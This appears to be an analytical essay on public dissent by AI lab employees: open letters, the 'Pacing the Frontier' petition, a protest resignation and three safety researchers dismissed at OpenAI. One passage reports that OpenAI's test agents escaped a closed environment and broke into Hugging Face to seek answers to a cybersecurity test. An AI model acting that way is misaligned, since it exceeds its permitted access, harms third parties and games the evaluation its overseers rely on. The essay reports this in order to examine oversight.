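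After the news site Vox exposed the agreements, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Embarrassment probably played a large part, since no new law had forced the change and few customers choose a chatbot by how its maker treats former staff. OpenAI also had a practical reason, because its current employees could see that they would face the same terms when they left. The change cost OpenAI little and did not affect how it trained its models.

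Jan Leike, who left OpenAI the same month, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Leike's move suggests that a well-known researcher can criticise a former employer without serious harm to their career, especially when a rival is hiring. It is much weaker evidence on whether a junior researcher can safely criticise a current employer.

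OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that April for alleged leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team devoted to keeping AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov had also spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a document of safety ideas with outside researchers to get their comments. OpenAI denied that his warnings about security had led to his dismissal.

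In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. Three of the field's most famous scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

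OpenAI answered that its employees could already use an anonymous hotline. California's Senate Bill 53 later gave the signatories part of what they wanted by protecting whistleblowers, though the bill had many other supporters.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The next large letter, on military use of AI, came in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse too and not to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

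The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. That would work only if people at each company didn't know where the others stood, so the signatories made their position public. Signing was risky because the government was threatening to punish a company for holding the position they supported, though they could sign anonymously.

Their leaders did not stand together. Within hours of the government ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement also restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a few days later, after much criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance. Objections from its employees may have contributed to that change. The letter can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, which came before it.

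### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

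The petition had 1,134 signatories when it came out on July 28 and 1,171 in a late-July copy of its website. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the total as 1,324 on August 2. The signatories at the top of the list were unusually senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name.

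The rank and file were less enthusiastic, or at least less likely to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people worked at each company:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

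These shares understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include people who don't work on models, such as salespeople. Many employees may also not have heard about the petition in time. The number of OpenAI signatories later reached 394. Many Meta employees signed, but xAI's staff were conspicuously absent.

### Common knowledge

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the petition "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Knowing that others know is important when people will act only if they expect others to join them.

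Eight researchers on a team of ten might want to delay a release, but each will ask for a delay only if she expects most of the others to back her. If their manager polls the team and tells each researcher privately that eight of the ten want a delay, each knows the result but not whether her colleagues heard it too, so she may still expect them to keep quiet. If the manager instead announces the result at a team meeting, each researcher sees the others hear it and has much less reason to hold back.

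Some invented numbers show how a public list of names might help. Suppose a researcher gains 4 by asking for a delay if her colleagues back her, and loses 10 if they don't. If the chance that they will back her is p, she should speak up when

4p − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p has to be above 0.71. A long list of signatories can raise p by showing her that many colleagues are worried too. Famous names can also reduce what she loses by standing alone, because it is hard to call her hysterical for a fear that the chief scientist has expressed in public. If standing alone costs her only 3, she should speak up when p is above 0.43.

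For the list to be believable, somebody needs to check that signatories work where they say they do, since anyone can type a false name into a web form. This matters most for anonymous signatories, because nobody else can ask them where they work. They made up nearly a quarter of the list on the first day.

The number of signatures grew by 190, or 17 percent, in the five days after publication. This is consistent with people becoming more willing to sign once they saw who else had, but some of the 190 probably signed late only because they had been on holiday.

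A list of signatures can also make people think they agree more than they do. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was glad "this is consensus across labs", although only about 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories had also agreed on very little. They wanted the option to slow down later, but the petition doesn't show how many of them would support delaying their own company's next model. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A researcher who wanted a delay would therefore learn from the petition that her colleagues were worried, but not whether they would back her.

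The petition's careful wording is probably why so many people signed. thezvi, who supported it, thought its vagueness was deliberate and wise, since people with quite different views of the danger could agree that governments should prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the petition was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising the better commutes it could bring.

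### When the boss signs too

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Signing was therefore hardly defiant at these two companies, and might even have pleased a manager.

Both careful and careless employees can sign a petition that their employer approves of, so a signature is weak evidence of courage. The petition also did not commit anyone to stop work, unlike the conditional pledge proposed on LessWrong in May.

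Dismissing the petition as public relations would still be unfair, because some people may have signed before they knew what their employer would do, and the anonymous signatories evidently saw some risk in using their names. Meta's view was less welcoming. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A signature from a Meta employee may therefore be stronger evidence of that person's own views than one from an Anthropic employee.

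Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". This is a better reply to chief executives than to engineers, who can't stop a company by themselves, though most chief executives would answer that a less careful rival would take the lead. Without waiting for the government, the companies could start designing the tools themselves, as Schulman suggested, or stop opposing rules that would bind all of them equally. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

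The petition was addressed to the US government. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, answered in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. The petition hadn't asked for a pause, but his answer suggests that he was not swayed by who had signed it. The White House accord that six companies signed three weeks later was voluntary.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He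 did not call either company's safety work fake. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought it was too weak for the pressure the companies were under and that private companies should not be making these decisions alone.

Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. He had worked there for only four months, so he may not have had many. Giving up his career in the field was probably the bigger sacrifice.

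Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years as more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

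This was unusual, because when people resign in protest, their former colleagues often keep quiet. Hubinger and Marks agreed that developers believe AI could kill everyone, but they did not endorse everything Coxon had written. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab most worried about AI, so an employee can say that AI is extremely dangerous without contradicting the company. It would have been braver for them to name a model they thought Anthropic should not have trained.

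The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a new committee on AI. The Republican leaders of both chambers showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat said privately that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

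The speaker of the New York City Council took Coxon more seriously and asked him to testify at a hearing on October 5, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Few 27-year-old engineers get such an invitation, and he would not have received it if he had stayed at Anthropic.

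David Robinson also left OpenAI, but a departure is poor evidence of a dispute about safety unless the person explains why they left. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, he suggested he would pursue a personal project. By October, Fortune was reporting that he had left to concentrate on safe AI. Both may have been true, since he had founded a company to work on safe AI. Counting every resignation as a protest would overestimate how often people leave over safety, but some people leave quietly to avoid trouble, and a count of explicit protests would miss them.

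### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Just over three weeks after Coxon resigned, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can notice misbehaviour, for example by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

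According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the first report said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that on October 9 the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did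 not disclose what any of the three had done, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

The three gave their side on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had worked within the company's norms, and that its policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while the investigation was under way. Each also described a separate case:

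- Korbak said that the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
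- Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior people supported his work with other companies. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such models.

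Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and Wang agrees that she opened the email. The disagreement is about what else happened, whether the rules were clear at the time, and why the company chose dismissal over a warning. OpenAI says the policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the rules changed after the event.

Both sides have reasons to give a slanted account. People who have lost their jobs would rather be seen as dismissed for defending safety than for being careless with secrets. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the three people it dismissed as untrustworthy rather than inconvenient, though it may also be withholding details for legal reasons or to protect their privacy. A lab does need to protect some secrets, and outside evaluators will get less access if employees are careless with the information that evaluators and labs share.

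An independent reviewer could settle much of this by reading the investigation's findings. The reviewer would check whether the rules were written down before the alleged violations, and how OpenAI had treated employees who made similar mistakes in work unrelated to safety. For example, dismissing a safety researcher for forwarding a confidential file to METR would look like retaliation if an engineer who forwarded one to a supplier had only received a warning, but OpenAI's account would be much more believable if the engineer had also been dismissed.

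### Did dissent earn respect or cost it?

Criticising their employers raised these employees' standing with some audiences and lowered it with others. Leike found a job at a rival, Kokotajlo became a well-known forecaster of AI's future, and Coxon got a hearing with legislators. Even Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed, went on to run a large investment fund. Like the engineer Roger Boisjoly after the Challenger disaster, most of them won admiration outside the company they had criticised.

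These are the successes that reporters write about. These accounts would not include a junior engineer who objected, got a bad review and left for a bank, or someone whose job offer from another lab was withdrawn without explanation. Respect also does not make up for lost access. Coxon can now speak to far more people, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is training, and his knowledge will go out of date within months.

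People who stayed, particularly senior people, could say alarming things without obvious harm to their careers. Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company cannot easily dismiss its chief scientist for urging caution, and Pachocki criticised the whole industry rather than a particular decision by OpenAI. Wang, by contrast, lost her job about two months after the petition that, according to the letter, took the word "pacing" from her. Nothing suggests that she lost it because of the petition, which almost 400 of her colleagues had signed and the company had endorsed.

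### What changed in training and releases

Employees' public protests don't seem to have stopped a training run or a release. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to growing concern, including the July petition. This is plausible, since managers could hardly ignore a hack and a thousand worried employees in the same month, but we can't tell what they would have done after the hack without the petition.

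The short pause ended on August 28, when OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its chief scientist had signed the petition a month earlier. The training was consistent with the petition, which didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, but it also shows how little the petition restrained OpenAI. Geoff Penington, another signatory at the company, didn't say he had stopped looking for big improvements in training, but he wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

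Coxon's resignation may have had more effect on outside scrutiny than on training. Four days after his post, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. By then OpenAI was also dealing with angry legislators and the aftermath of the hack, so the promise can't be credited to Coxon alone.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and in November OpenAI announced METR as one of its embedded evaluators. Public attention to the dismissals may have made it harder for OpenAI to break its promise, or OpenAI may have meant to keep it all along.

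The clearest change to a release came from ordinary work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had failed the company's alignment tests. The people who designed and ran those tests influenced the decision without resigning or signing an open letter, because the company had agreed beforehand that the results would count. Public alarm that month may have made managers take the results more seriously.

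### What the others learn from a dismissal

The three researchers wrote in their letter that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. On X, Wang warned those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next". No one has measured how much OpenAI's staff have changed their behaviour. Forlini reported that employees were still arguing about the dismissals a week later, so not all of them had fallen silent.

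A dismissal can silence people even if the company had a good reason for it. Suppose twenty employees regularly talk to METR, and the company dismisses one of them without explanation. If she had sent files through a private email account, the other nineteen could keep talking to METR through the approved system. If she had been too frank, all nineteen would need to be more guarded. They don't know which it was, so the cautious ones will assume she was too frank. OpenAI's charge of a "breach of trust" also affects how employees see one another. A colleague who talked a lot to evaluators used to seem devoted to safety but may now seem careless with secrets, so she earns less esteem for being open, even from people who value openness.

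The fear most affects the employees who know the most, because only people who handle sensitive information can mishandle it. An employee can write that AI may kill everyone, as Hubinger did, without revealing anything confidential. Telling an outsider that a specific model failed a specific test last week is far riskier for the employee, but also far more useful to a regulator. Employees could therefore dissent publicly and often while the lab's most important problems stay hidden.

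Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company could publish a list of what staff may tell a named evaluator without asking, what needs approval, and who must answer requests for approval within a day or two. It could also promise a warning for a first honest mistake, and let someone outside the company review the dismissal of anyone who had worked with evaluators. METR could check whether the rules were working by counting how many employees approached it with concerns each month and seeing whether that number had fallen since October.
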